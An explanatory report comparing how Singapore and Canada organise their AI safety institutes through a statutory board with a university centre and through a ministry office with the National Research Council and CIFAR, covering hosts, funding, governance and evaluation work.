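# How Singapore and Canada run their AI safety institutes through universities and research bodies

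## What an AI safety institute does and why its host matters

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that studies advanced AI systems and tests them for risks, such as whether a chatbot could help someone plan a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. The United Kingdom launched the first one in November 2023, and nine countries and the European Union now belong to an international network of these bodies. Most have no power to regulate, so they can test a model and report what they find but cannot stop a company from releasing it. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which does similar work and also enforces the EU's AI law.

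AI safety institutes usually keep their testers inside government. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found each of them within a ministry or an agency that answers to one. Singapore instead designated the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), as its institute in May 2024. Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with an office in the innovation ministry, but assigned the research to the National Research Council (NRC) and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR).

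These choices raise the question of whether a government with good universities and only a small testing team gains academic depth by placing research outside government. Doing so might also weaken the research's links to government testing and policy. If the links do turn out weaker, the host may be the cause, or funding, timing and a shortage of large domestic AI developers might have had the same effect with any host.

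Neither country's institute is strictly university-run. A government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), has overall charge of Singapore's. According to the institute's website, IMDA develops baseline policy, deals with foreign governments and works with the centre at NTU on the technical side. A ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), houses Canada's institute. The institute's two research partners are CIFAR, an independent organisation that funds researchers, and the NRC, the federal government's own research agency, so the government does part of the research itself.

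The Canadian institute shares the abbreviation CAISI with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the AI Safety Institute until the US Department of Commerce renamed it in June 2025. In American writing, "CAISI" nearly always refers to the US centre.

### From Bletchley to the international network

The British institute began as a taskforce that the UK government announced in April 2023 to study the most capable general-purpose models. Ministers made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, at the close of an international summit at Bletchley Park. Representatives of 28 countries, including China, and of the EU had agreed there to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned that the most capable models might cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and resolved to develop "relevant public sector capability"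 and support an international network of research on the subject.

On the second day, a smaller group met without China. It consisted of ten countries, the EU and developers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records its conclusions. The participants accepted that new models need rigorous assessment before and after release, and the governments planned to invest in public testing capability "depending on their circumstances". This wording left each government free to decide where to house that capability.

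Canada and Singapore both belonged to this group. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, a press release from the same day, Singapore's Josephine Teo announced that IMDA, a government agency, would work with the British institute to build tools for evaluating the most advanced models, while Canada's François-Philippe Champagne spoke of the knowledge developed by "our AI institutes", presumably the national research centres Amii, Mila and Vector. Both countries eventually drew on government agencies and their research communities.

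At the second summit, held in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, the same ten countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). In it they declared an ambition to build a network and praised the creation of "public and/or government-backed institutions" that facilitate safety research, testing "and/or" guidance. The wording probably had to be loose because existing institutes differed a good deal. It covers both a team of civil servants and a university centre with state money and a state mandate.

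The network began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that Germany and Italy had signed at Seoul. Neither was a founding member, though Kenya became one without having signed. The network's mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) describes its members as technical organisations and sets out four areas of common work: research, testing, guidance, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development.

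A year later, after a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. The membership stayed the same. A UK government press release of 9 December, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The Singapore institute's website uses the new name, while the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's website still uses the old one.

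### The jobs an institute may do

Governments have never agreed on a standard list of duties for AI safety institutes. The UK government named three when it set up the first one: evaluating advanced systems, driving foundational research, and passing information between government, companies, academics and other countries. Araujo and colleagues also counted three for the first wave of institutes, but listed them as research, standards and cooperation, with evaluation central to all of them. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) reports on an Oxford workshop where participants suggested that institutes might evaluate models, develop standards and coordinate between other parties. Together, these lists cover five kinds of work, which a single institute may or may not combine.

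Basic research is the slowest kind of work. It covers questions such as why a model behaves as it does or how to train one that is safer from the start, and it usually produces a published paper. Evaluation means testing particular models, often against a deadline, since a new version may replace the one under test within months. Guidance and standards turn the results into instructions that companies can follow. In July 2024, for example, the American institute published a draft guide to managing the misuse of powerful models, which covered how to set risk thresholds and protect a model from theft.

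The remaining two jobs, advising ministers and working with foreign counterparts, depend less on science than on the institute's position relative to government. Advising ministers requires someone who knows which decision is coming up and can get a finding to the right official in time. Under the plan in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would send up-to-date information to a risk unit in the same ministry. Work with foreign counterparts includes joint tests, exchanges of results, and agreements that someone has to sign on the state's behalf.

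An institute can be part of government and still leave some of these jobs to others. Araujo and colleagues report that, as of October 2024, Japan's institute had said it would not conduct research and development itself, and it planned to draw on evaluations and research from its partners abroad. A small research programme therefore doesn't imply a weak link to government, and a large one may not imply a strong link.

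### Evaluations and pre-deployment testing

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how safely it behaves. The British AI Safety Institute (2024) described an early example in a paper on its approach to evaluations. Researchers wrote profiles of teenagers with various school interests, hobbies and personalities, then had a language model act as the teenager's friend and recommend a career. They checked whether the advice changed with the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations. For one teenager who liked French and history, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time when the parents were affluent. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74% of the time.

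Like most evaluations, the example uses a fixed set of inputs, a deliberate change to one of them, and an outcome that the researchers can count. Also like most evaluations, it can't certify a model as safe or unsafe, because it only shows a bias in one kind of conversation. The British institute said that it did not aim to designate any system as "safe" and that it took no responsibility for release decisions.

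Other methods take more people and more time. In red-teaming, experts spend hours trying to break a model's safeguards. In a human uplift study, researchers test whether people can do a harmful task more easily with the model than with existing tools such as internet search. In agent evaluations, researchers check both the actions and the written output of systems that carry out long tasks semi-autonomously with tools such as a web browser.

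Pre-deployment testing means running such tests before the developer releases the model. The career test would work the same way on an unreleased model, but only the developer can give researchers access at that stage. Researchers therefore depend on the developer's cooperation or on a legal duty, and at Bletchley the companies accepted a shared objective, not a legal duty. Without early access, testers can still do careful work on public models, but their results come after the launch decision. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that none of the African benchmarking projects it examined documented access to a model before its release.

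### What the host decides

The host of an institute is the organisation that employs its researchers and whose rules they work under. An institute may have more than one host, as Canada's does. The choice of host affects, among other things, how quickly researchers can switch to urgent work. A government can tell its civil servants to drop everything for a model coming out in a few days, but it can't tell a professor with a grant to do the same, because she works for a university that expects her to teach and promotes her for publications.

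An institute's host largely determines who chooses its research questions. In government-directed research, a department sets the questions, while in investigator-led research, researchers propose them and expert reviewers choose among the proposals. Canada runs government-directed research through the NRC and investigator-led research through CIFAR, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister who answers for the institute in parliament. Direction by a ministry lets an institute respond quickly but also exposes it to changes in political priorities. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts two shifts of mandate in 15 months and reports that the later one pushed civil-society concerns out of scope. Academic review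 would have made such a rapid change harder, whether or not the change was wise.

Academic careers depend on publishing methods that others can repeat, but an AI safety institute may need to keep its methods secret. The British institute keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent people from manipulating the results, and it publishes only some of its findings. In 2023 the UK government went further and said that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. That seems too strong as a general rule, because governments have long given security clearance to outside scientists. But clearance takes time, and secrets are harder to keep at a university whose staff and students come from many countries.

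Araujo and colleagues thought that government status had probably also helped the first institutes get models from companies, because a company that refuses a government may face stricter rules later. They had no comparable institute outside government to check this against.

The host also determines who can speak for the state. A university researcher can present results at an international meeting, but she cannot commit her country to a joint programme or promise a company that the government will protect its data. Singapore and Canada both kept this authority with officials, which is the main reason neither handed its institute over entirely to academics.

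Independence is harder to assign to one kind of host. Adan and colleagues say an independent evaluator needs freedom to judge and publish without undue influence from developers or infrastructure suppliers, the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and enough continuity to keep doing so. A university offers much of the first, but its researchers may still rely on a company's free credits or on a grant that ends in two years. Adan and colleagues also distinguish authority over a test's design from control of the computing power, money and model access behind it. Kenya's state institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the network's joint test of AI agents in 2025, but according to the published reports, a lead institute ran them. Government status alone therefore did not give Kenya's institute that control.

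In 2024, Araujo and colleagues could not yet say whether Singapore's institute worked like the first wave of institutes. They doubted that Canada's would reach the forefront of evaluation, citing its resources, talent and access to the top AI companies. They did not cite its choice of host.

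## How Singapore made a university centre its AI safety institute

The government committed the money behind Singapore's institute almost three years before the institute existed, and for a broader purpose. In July 2021 IMDA and the National Research Foundation (NRF), a funding agency in the Prime Minister's Office, promised S$50 million over five years to build "digital trust", meaning people's confidence in digital products and in the organisations behind them. IMDA's *Singapore to Invest S$50 Million Over Next Five Years* (2021) lists three priorities: technologies that let organisations learn from data without exposing it, new ways of verifying identity online, and the testing of digital products. This testing could include AI, but the announcement did not mention the dangers of advanced models.

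On 1 June 2022 Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, announced that IMDA had appointed NTU to set up a national Digital Trust Centre with this money. According to the Economic Development Board's *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies*, Lam Kwok Yan, a professor and associate vice-president at the university, would lead it. IMDA wrote in *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022) that the centre would support research at universities and research institutes, help companies turn the results into products, run a sandbox where businesses could test ways of sharing data, and train 100 researchers.

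Much of this concerned privacy. Homomorphic encryption, for example, lets a computer calculate on data it cannot read, so a hospital could have an outside firm analyse encrypted records without the firm ever seeing a patient's name. But the centre's brief also included AI. IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* lists "solutions to evaluate the trustworthiness of AI systems" among the centre's key areas, alongside privacy.

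Teo launched the centre in June 2022 and the grant started on 1 October, but Lam gives the launch date as 1 November in his message in the Digital Trust Centre's *About Us*.

On the day of Teo's announcement, IMDA also signed a memorandum of understanding with a Montreal centre of expertise on AI (CEIMIA, from its French initials). The two would show how privacy technologies could help organisations share data across borders, and IMDA made the new university centre its "implementation partner". The AI safety institute would later split its work in much the same way, with IMDA making the agreements and the university centre doing technical work under them.

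### The designation of 22 May 2024

IMDA designated the Digital Trust Centre as Singapore's AI Safety Institute on 22 May 2024, the second day of the Seoul summit. The centre reported this in a two-line notice, *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024).

IMDA's reasons for choosing the centre can only be inferred, but the choice was convenient. The centre already had a grant, a host and a director, and its brief already covered testing AI systems. A new government body would have needed all of these, and probably a new budget, at a time when Singapore wanted an institute to bring to its talks with other countries. Designating the centre needed only a decision by IMDA, which was already paying for part of it.

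The centre gained a wider remit along with the name. IMDA gave it four research areas: methods for testing AI models, safe practices in designing and deploying them, "content assurance", and governance and policy. Content assurance means reducing the risks of AI-generated material, for instance by adding a hidden watermark to an image so that people can trace its origin. IMDA kept its own AI governance work and said the centre would provide "science-based input" to it.

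The new name also helped the centre form ties abroad. By IMDA's account, the institute entered discussions with its American and British counterparts about joint research, shared methods and training. GovInsider's *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts* describes the later agreement with Britain, which pairs IMDA with the UK's science and technology ministry and the Digital Trust Centre with the British institute. In 2022 the centre had carried out an agreement that IMDA signed, but now it had a state institute as its own counterpart. A privacy research centre would probably not have had that standing without the designation.

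NTU remained the host, Lam remained in charge, and the 2022 grant continued to fund the work. Some of the institute's research programme seems to be existing work relabelled. The Digital Trust Centre's *About us* page for the institute lists six projects, three at NTU, two at the state research agency A*STAR and one at the National University of Singapore. The page also gives each project's relevance to the institute. For a project on verifying computations when some participants are malicious, the entry is "Enhance LLM". A project that the centre had chosen for AI safety from the start would probably have a clearer connection to it.

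The centre's staff also reflect its older purpose. The Digital Trust Centre's *Our People* page lists about 30 people besides the professors. Six of them include AI safety or the red-teaming of AI models among their interests, and about as many include blockchain. Others work on encryption, digital identity or administration. This count is rough, because listed interests are a poor guide to how people spend their time, and it leaves out IMDA's staff. Still, the group doing AI safety research at the centre looks closer in size to a university laboratory than to a national testing agency.

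### What IMDA does and what the centre does

Officially, IMDA handles policy and foreign partnerships and shares the technical work with the centre. The biographies of the people involved suggest that IMDA has a larger role than this.

Lee Wan Sie runs AI governance and safety at IMDA. She is also the institute's Head for Policy and the executive director of the AI Verify Foundation, which is connected with IMDA's AI testing toolkit. According to her OECD speaker biography, *Wan Sie Lee*, her job at the institute includes "setting the direction and priorities" for AI safety research and engineering in Singapore. So a government official sets the general direction of the research, although a university employs the centre's researchers. Vanessa Wilfred, a deputy director at IMDA, was also on the institute's founding team, according to the event notice *AI Governance in Singapore*.

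Lam is executive director of both the Digital Trust Centre and the institute, and is still an associate vice-president of NTU, according to his Singapore Conference on AI biography, *Kwok Yan LAM* (2025). His field is cybersecurity. He taught at Tsinghua University in Beijing from 2002 to 2010, founded a security company in the 1990s, and has worked part-time for Interpol on new technology. Until 2025 he also directed two other research centres. His background fits the centre's original purpose and should help him deal with government and industry. He has also long divided his time among several jobs.

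IMDA directs the centre but does not choose every project. The centre runs competitive grant calls, in which researchers at Singapore's universities and research institutes propose their own projects. One of its two committees consists almost entirely of professors. Robert Deng of Singapore Management University chairs that committee, and only two of its seven members come from NTU.

The other committee is the more powerful one, judging by its members, although the centre's staff page does not describe its duties. IMDA's chief executive and an NTU vice-president co-chair it. Ten of the 15 listed members come from government ministries and agencies, including the defence ministry, the Cyber Security Agency and the NRF. One of the ten is Denise Wong of IMDA's Data Innovation and Protection Group, which also includes Lee's unit, according to the Singapore Government Directory's *AI Governance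 & Safety* entry. The list is probably some years old, since it uses a former name for the communications ministry. But if the committee still has a similar make-up, the government has far more say over this centre than it usually has over a university laboratory.

### Why the agency matters: what a statutory board can do

Singapore runs many public services through statutory boards such as IMDA, each created by its own act of Parliament. IMDA has its own chief executive, staff and budget, and it answers to a minister but is not a department of the ministry. This helps the institute because a statutory board has the authority of the state and some freedom to hire specialists and work with companies.

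A university centre has little of IMDA's authority. IMDA regulates telecommunications and the media, and it oversees data protection through the Personal Data Protection Commission. It can issue guidance that companies expect a regulator to take seriously, and it can act for Singapore in agreements with other governments' agencies. A researcher at the centre who finds that a chatbot leaks personal data can publish the result or report it. The regulator can ask the company what it will do about the leak, and may have legal powers if the company broke data protection law.

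IMDA has authority over telecoms and media but does not regulate AI models. So although one of the Singapore institute's parent bodies is a regulator, the institute, like most of its counterparts, has no regulatory power over the systems it studies.

The NRF publishes the five-year national research plans and, together with IMDA, pays for the centre, but it does not run the institute or set its policy. Its representative has had a seat on the centre's main committee. When the current grant ends, the NRF will be one of the bodies that decide whether the centre gets another.

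### The S$50 million is not the institute's budget

The S$50 million grant is the only sum that the Singapore AI Safety Institute gives on its website. It is not comparable with the budgets of other national institutes, because it predates the centre's designation as the institute by about a year and a half and covers everything the centre does.

The funding averages S$10 million a year over five years. It pays for research grants at several universities, innovation grants to companies, the centre's own engineers, the sandbox and training. A good part of the money therefore goes to projects outside the centre, some of which have nothing to do with AI. Neither the institute nor the centre gives a separate figure for AI safety, but it must be well below S$10 million a year unless the centre has dropped most of its original work.

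Besides the grant, the institute has the work of IMDA staff, whom IMDA pays from its own budget. Its total cost is therefore an unknown share of the grant plus an unknown share of IMDA's spending. If many IMDA officials work on it, the institute could be considerably bigger than its academic half suggests.

No official document describing the centre gives an end date for the grant. Lam wrote that IMDA and the NRF had invested the money "over the next five years". Counting from the start in October 2022, the grant would end around the end of September 2027, roughly a year from now.

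There are signs that the centre will continue. Its grant came out of the national research plan for 2021 to 2025. The government's next plan, *Research, Innovation and Enterprise 2030 Plan*, commits S$37 billion to research from 2026 to 2030 and says the Digital Trust Centre "will provide a common platform" to develop, test and apply technologies for safe and trustworthy AI. The old plan listed privacy and identity technologies, but this passage mentions only AI. If that reflects a real change of priorities, AI safety could become the centre's main task instead of one among several.

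However, the passage does not mention the institute or give a funding figure for the centre, so it is a weaker commitment than a budget line. The whole digital part of the plan receives S$1.2 billion, which also has to cover work on AI, quantum technology and cybersecurity. Another S$5 billion is in reserve for later needs, and the government could spend some of it on AI safety.

More money for AI research is on the way, and the centre may have to compete for it. In January 2026 the government announced over S$1 billion for public AI research up to 2030. Part of it will pay for new research centres of excellence, with responsible AI among the priority areas, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's release *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026). The ministry did not name the AI safety institute in the release. The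 2030 plan also adds a programme on AI security, funded from the national cybersecurity research budget, which will cover attacks on AI systems and attacks that use them. Both subjects overlap with the institute's work. The new money could strengthen the institute if its researchers win some of it, or it could build up rival groups elsewhere with better funding and less direction from IMDA.

### Two managements under one name

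Official descriptions differ on what the institute is. IMDA originally designated the Digital Trust Centre itself as the institute. The centre says both that it is Singapore's AI safety institute and that it "houses" the institute, as if the two were separate. The institute's website lists IMDA and the centre side by side under "Who We Are". This last description best fits how the work is divided, but it is also the furthest from the original designation.

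Partners have to deal with this ambiguity. When IMDA signed an agreement with Microsoft in June 2026, CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* reported that one planned project would involve "IMDA, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Microsoft", as though IMDA were not part of the institute. Four months later the digital ministry, rather than IMDA or the centre, signed Singapore's agreement with Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models*. A foreign partner may not care which office signs, but it matters more if something goes wrong, such as a leak of confidential test results, because the people who promised confidentiality and the people who handled the data may work for different organisations.

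A single institute also gets a country of Singapore's size more attention abroad than a policy unit and a research centre would under separate names. In October 2026 the United Nations' technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited Singapore's institute as a model for other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must*.

The harder problem is that different people have authority over the research and over the researchers. Lee sets priorities but does not employ the centre's staff. Lam manages them but answers to NTU as well as to IMDA. This hardly matters as long as the two agree. In a dispute, IMDA could use its position as funder and co-chair to press for change, but it could not simply reassign the researchers. No public record shows that such a dispute has happened.

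Both IMDA and the centre also have a duty to promote the industry. IMDA develops Singapore's digital economy as well as regulating parts of it, and the centre's aims include helping companies adopt new technology. The centre's main committee has included a representative of the software company Salesforce and a director of Google Cloud, whose parent company develops some of the most capable AI models. Those seats date from the centre's work on data and privacy, and there is no evidence that either member has influenced any AI test. But if one reason for placing an institute in a university is to make it independent of developers, this arrangement provides less independence than the university's name would suggest.

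Teo sees no conflict here. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026), she called safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition", because companies and researchers would prefer a country whose AI they could trust. Her argument is reasonable up to a point. A country that promotes itself as trustworthy has a motive to test carefully, but that motive weakens when a test result would embarrass a company that the government wants to attract.

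She also said that governments need to keep building internal expertise, because otherwise they cannot judge for themselves whether a risk is acceptable. The centre's researchers are not internal in that sense, because they work for a university under a grant, and research fellows on grants usually have contracts that end when the grant does. If the money stopped in 2027, IMDA would keep the policy staff and the agreements with foreign governments, and it could name another body as the institute as easily as it named the centre. But it would lose access to many of the researchers, who would probably be gone well before a new host could replace them.

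## How Canada divided its institute between a ministry, the National Research Council and CIFAR

Singapore gave a new title to a centre it already funded, whereas Canada set aside money for an AI safety institute and then took about seven months to decide what the institute would be. It settled on three parts, each in an existing organisation: an office in the ministry, ISED, that handles policy and foreign partners, a grant programme at CIFAR, and a set of government projects at the NRC. Separate documents link the ministry to the NRC and CIFAR, and they give it much more say over the NRC's work than over CIFAR's.

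### From the budget to the launch

According to *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2024), François-Philippe Champagne, then the innovation minister, first signalled his interest in an institute during the Bletchley summit in November 2023. The federal budget of April 2024 promised C$2.4 billion for AI. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada later itemised the package in a briefing note: C$2 billion for computing infrastructure, C$200 million for regional agencies to support start-ups and AI adoption, C$100 million for the NRC to help small businesses use AI, C$50 million for workers whose jobs AI affects, and C$50 million over five years for the safety institute, about 2% of the total.

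The budget did not settle the institute's form. Commentators at the University of Toronto were still considering possible designs in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What might the Canadian AI Safety Institute look like?*

Champagne launched the institute in Montréal on 12 November 2024. The international network held its first meeting in San Francisco eight days later, which probably set the deadline, since Canada would otherwise have attended with only a budget line for its institute. By the launch, the government had decided on the institute's structure but not on all of its work. A senior official told Hemmadi, on condition of anonymity, that the government was still working out which risks the institute would check for and whether it would try to assess models before their release.

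The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) presented the institute as part of a wider plan that included the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill to regulate the development of AI. The bill died in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau ended the parliamentary session. Evan Solomon, who took the new post of AI minister that May, did not plan to bring it back, according to BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. The institute has therefore worked without the planned law.

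### The office in the ministry

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) is the country's industry ministry, and its legal name is still the Department of Industry. At the launch, the government gave its new office two jobs, "overseeing the research agenda and engaging with international partners". Less than two weeks later, in a briefing note dated 25 November 2024, ISED described them as policy coordination and international engagement, and it kept that wording in 2025. The second description is more modest and fits the arrangement better, because overseeing a research agenda requires some control over what the researchers work on. ISED has a fair amount of that control at the NRC but little at CIFAR.

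Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) can sign agreements for the state, as it did when it signed a memorandum on AI safety with Australia's industry department. Canada and Australia also jointly lead research on AI-generated content for the international network of AI safety institutes. According to ISED, the Canadian institute hosted the network's third in-person meeting in Vancouver in 2025, where members decided on priorities and governance.

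The office's director and staff size are much harder to find. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's page lists a shared email address but no director or staff number. Ministers usually speak for the institute. In April 2026, for example, Solomon announced that it had gained access to OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). Senior officials sometimes speak for it too. According to a transcript on openparliament.ca, Mark Schaan, an associate deputy minister, cited the institute when a member of Parliament asked him about banning superintelligent AI. But his answer doesn't show that he runs it.

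Singapore names the people in charge on both sides of its institute. In Canada, the most visible people are the two professors who direct CIFAR's programme, but they do not head the institute. Anyone who wants to hold it to account or ask why it chose one project over another has to start with the minister's office or the shared address.

### CIFAR and the contribution agreement

CIFAR is a Toronto-based charity funded by the governments of Canada, Alberta and Québec, as well as by foundations, companies and individuals. It already ran the national AI strategy, in which the federal government has invested about C$742 million since 2017 and which created the national AI institutes Mila, Amii and the Vector Institute. So when the government wanted to fund academic research on AI safety, it already had a way to do so through CIFAR.

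CIFAR gives grants to researchers who remain employed by universities and other organisations and subject to their employers' rules. Hemmadi reported that CIFAR's programme also subsidises staff scientists at the three AI institutes. A professor with a CIFAR grant therefore answers to CIFAR for the project and to her university for nearly everything else, and she may never deal with ISED.

The federal money reaches CIFAR through a contribution agreement. A contribution is a kind of transfer payment, in which the Canadian government pays for something it considers worthwhile without acquiring goods or services for itself. To buy a service, such as a test of a particular chatbot, ISED would normally need a procurement contract. The other common kind of federal transfer payment is a grant, whose recipient has to qualify for the money but, unlike the recipient of a contribution, does not normally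 have to account for the spending afterwards.

An agreement of this kind usually works as follows:

1. Parliament approves money that the ministry may spend on transfer payments.
2. The ministry and the recipient sign an agreement. It sets the purpose, the maximum amount, the kinds of cost that the money may cover, and the reports that the recipient must send.
3. The recipient, here CIFAR, issues calls for proposals, has experts review them, and makes its own agreements with the researchers it chooses.
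4. The ministry pays in instalments, reads the reports, and may send auditors. It can withhold money, or recover money that the recipient spent on something the agreement doesn't allow.

This gives ISED power over the purpose of the programme. It can require that the money go to AI safety, that CIFAR spend some of it on a particular theme, and that the results be public. But it is not supposed to run the competition. Under federal rules, a recipient that passes contribution money on to others is generally supposed to choose them independently, with little guidance from the ministry, and not to act as the government's agent. An official could ask CIFAR for more work on deepfakes, but could not properly tell it to fund a particular laboratory or reject a critic of the government. ISED's briefing notes mention the agreement with CIFAR but not its terms, which may be stricter or looser than usual.

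The checks also track spending better than they assess scientific quality. An auditor can establish that CIFAR paid a laboratory for an eligible project and that the laboratory spent the money on salaries and computing, but not whether its new method for detecting fake videos works. For that, ISED has to rely on CIFAR's reviewers, later publications or its own specialists.

The steps also take time. CIFAR had opened its first call by 12 February 2025, with a deadline of 27 February, and the grants followed in June. Four months is quick for academic funding but far too slow for a government that wants to know about a model released the week before.

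One payment doesn't fit the description "investigator-led" well. In July 2025 the federal government committed C$1 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend, led by the British institute. BetaKit reported that the Canadian institute would pay the money through CIFAR. The government announced the recipient, and CIFAR passed the money on. CIFAR may well have agreed with the choice, since Elissa Strome, who runs the AI strategy there, praised the project. Still, the payment shows that ISED can fund its own choices through CIFAR when CIFAR is willing.

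### Who steers CIFAR's programme

CIFAR appointed Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis as the programme's co-directors in December 2024. According to CIFAR's *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed co-directors of the CAISI Research Program* (2024), Papernot works on the security and privacy of machine learning, and Régis is a law professor at the University of Montréal who studies AI governance and the regulation of AI in healthcare. Papernot belongs to the Vector Institute and Régis to Mila, both part of the network built under the national AI strategy.

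They lead a research council that had nine other members in February 2025, according to *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025). The members came from the three AI institutes, the NRC and the University of British Columbia, and included Strome from CIFAR. Lowey mentions no seat for ISED. In Singapore, by contrast, government officials hold most of the listed seats on the Digital Trust Centre's main committee. The NRC represents the government on Canada's council, but it is a research agency with no responsibility for AI policy.

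The co-directors told a CIFAR webinar that the programme would begin with known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, misinformation and loss of privacy, and set aside for now the possibility that AI far more intelligent than people might threaten humanity's survival. They also excluded research on the environmental effects of AI, to make the money go further. Strome had taken a slightly different position at the launch, when she told Hemmadi that the institute "can't ignore" existential risks.

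Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who founded Mila, influences the agenda in several ways. He leads the international scientific report on AI safety, which was the first guide to priorities for CIFAR's programme, according to CIFAR's own account of the launch, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024). He also chairs a group of government advisers who work with the institute on its research priorities, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group*. Few people know the subject better, but the research community is small, so the government can get few independent second opinions. Several of the people who advise on the agenda also belong to the institutes that benefit from it. The co-directors' early focus on present harms suggests that they do not simply follow Bengio, who is well known for his warnings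 about more extreme risks.

### The National Research Council and the memorandum

The NRC, whose scientists are public employees, does the work that the ministry can't ask of CIFAR. At the launch, the government assigned it projects on federal priorities such as cybersecurity, and projects with other countries' institutes. Brooks added national security to the list. By late 2025 the NRC had begun 13 projects, including ones on deepfake detection, safe robots and the risks of autonomous AI agents.

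ISED and the NRC work together under a memorandum of understanding. A contribution agreement makes sense between the government and an outside body, which can enforce it against each other. ISED and the NRC are both parts of the federal government, so their memorandum is an administrative arrangement that neither could enforce against the other in court. Such a memorandum typically records what each side will do, how money will move between them, and how they will settle disagreements. ISED's notes don't give the terms of this one either.

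An arrangement like this lets a project start from a government need. If officials worry that criminals will use cloned voices to defraud taxpayers, ISED can take the problem to the NRC, which proposes a team, a plan and a cost. Once the two agree, work can begin without a public call for proposals, and they can change the plan midway if the fraudsters change their methods. Under the contribution agreement, ISED could suggest voice fraud to CIFAR as a theme, but would then have to wait to see who applied.

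ISED still has less control over the NRC's scientists than it would over a testing team inside the ministry. The NRC has its own president and managers, and other work to do, so an ISED official cannot order one of its scientists to drop a project. The ministry has to ask, and if the NRC refuses, the dispute goes to senior officials or ministers. Nothing in ISED's notes suggests that such a dispute has happened. The NRC's advantage is that handling government requests is a normal part of its job.

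ISED also has memoranda on cooperation with Australia and with the Canadian AI company Cohere, but only its memorandum with the NRC sets up part of the institute.

Both government bodies also promote the industry, as IMDA does in Singapore. In 2024 the NRC received C$100 million to help small businesses build and use AI, twice the institute's budget. ISED is responsible for economic growth, and Champagne defended the institute partly on economic grounds, arguing that trust would encourage businesses to adopt AI and so raise productivity. The academic part of the institute is under less pressure to promote the industry than the government part, although CIFAR's co-directors also call safety a condition for adoption.

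### Where the first C$50 million goes

The institute's budget of C$50 million over five years averages C$10 million a year. CIFAR receives C$27 million, or C$5.4 million a year if it spends the money evenly over the same period.

CIFAR's money almost certainly comes out of the institute's budget, although Brooks mentions both sums in CIFAR's account without saying so. Hemmadi reported that the government was giving CIFAR the money "for its part of the program". The breakdown of the 2024 budget also suggests this, because its five items add up to exactly C$2.4 billion and only the institute's line would naturally cover a safety programme at CIFAR.

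That leaves ISED and the NRC C$23 million between them, or C$4.6 million a year, to cover the office, the international work and all of the NRC's projects. Assuming a specialist costs C$200,000 a year in salary and overheads, C$4.6 million would pay for 23 people and nothing else. Spending on computing and travel would reduce that number, while staff whom ISED and the NRC pay from their ordinary budgets would raise it. This rough estimate is the best available guide to the size of the government side.

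Annual spending was probably below the C$10 million average at first, because the institute opened in November 2024 and CIFAR announced its first grants seven months later. Counted from the launch, the five years would end in November 2029.

Most of the computing power is funded outside the institute's budget. Academics can use infrastructure funded by the government's separate C$2 billion programme, but Papernot told the webinar that this money was "really just keeping us afloat". An institute's ability to study large models depends heavily on computing power, so comparing budgets alone can overstate or understate what an institute can do.

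Canada still looks better funded than Singapore for AI safety. Its C$10 million a year is for AI safety alone. The Digital Trust Centre's grant also averages S$10 million a year, and the two currencies are worth roughly the same, but the grant pays for privacy, digital identity and other work as well. Neither figure covers all of the officials who work on AI safety.

### The new money in 2026

In June 2026 the government promised the institute another C$50 million in its new strategy, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, to help it track emerging risks, advance technical research and carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models". In a briefing note four days after the launch, ISED called the money "additional", so the total is now C$100 million.

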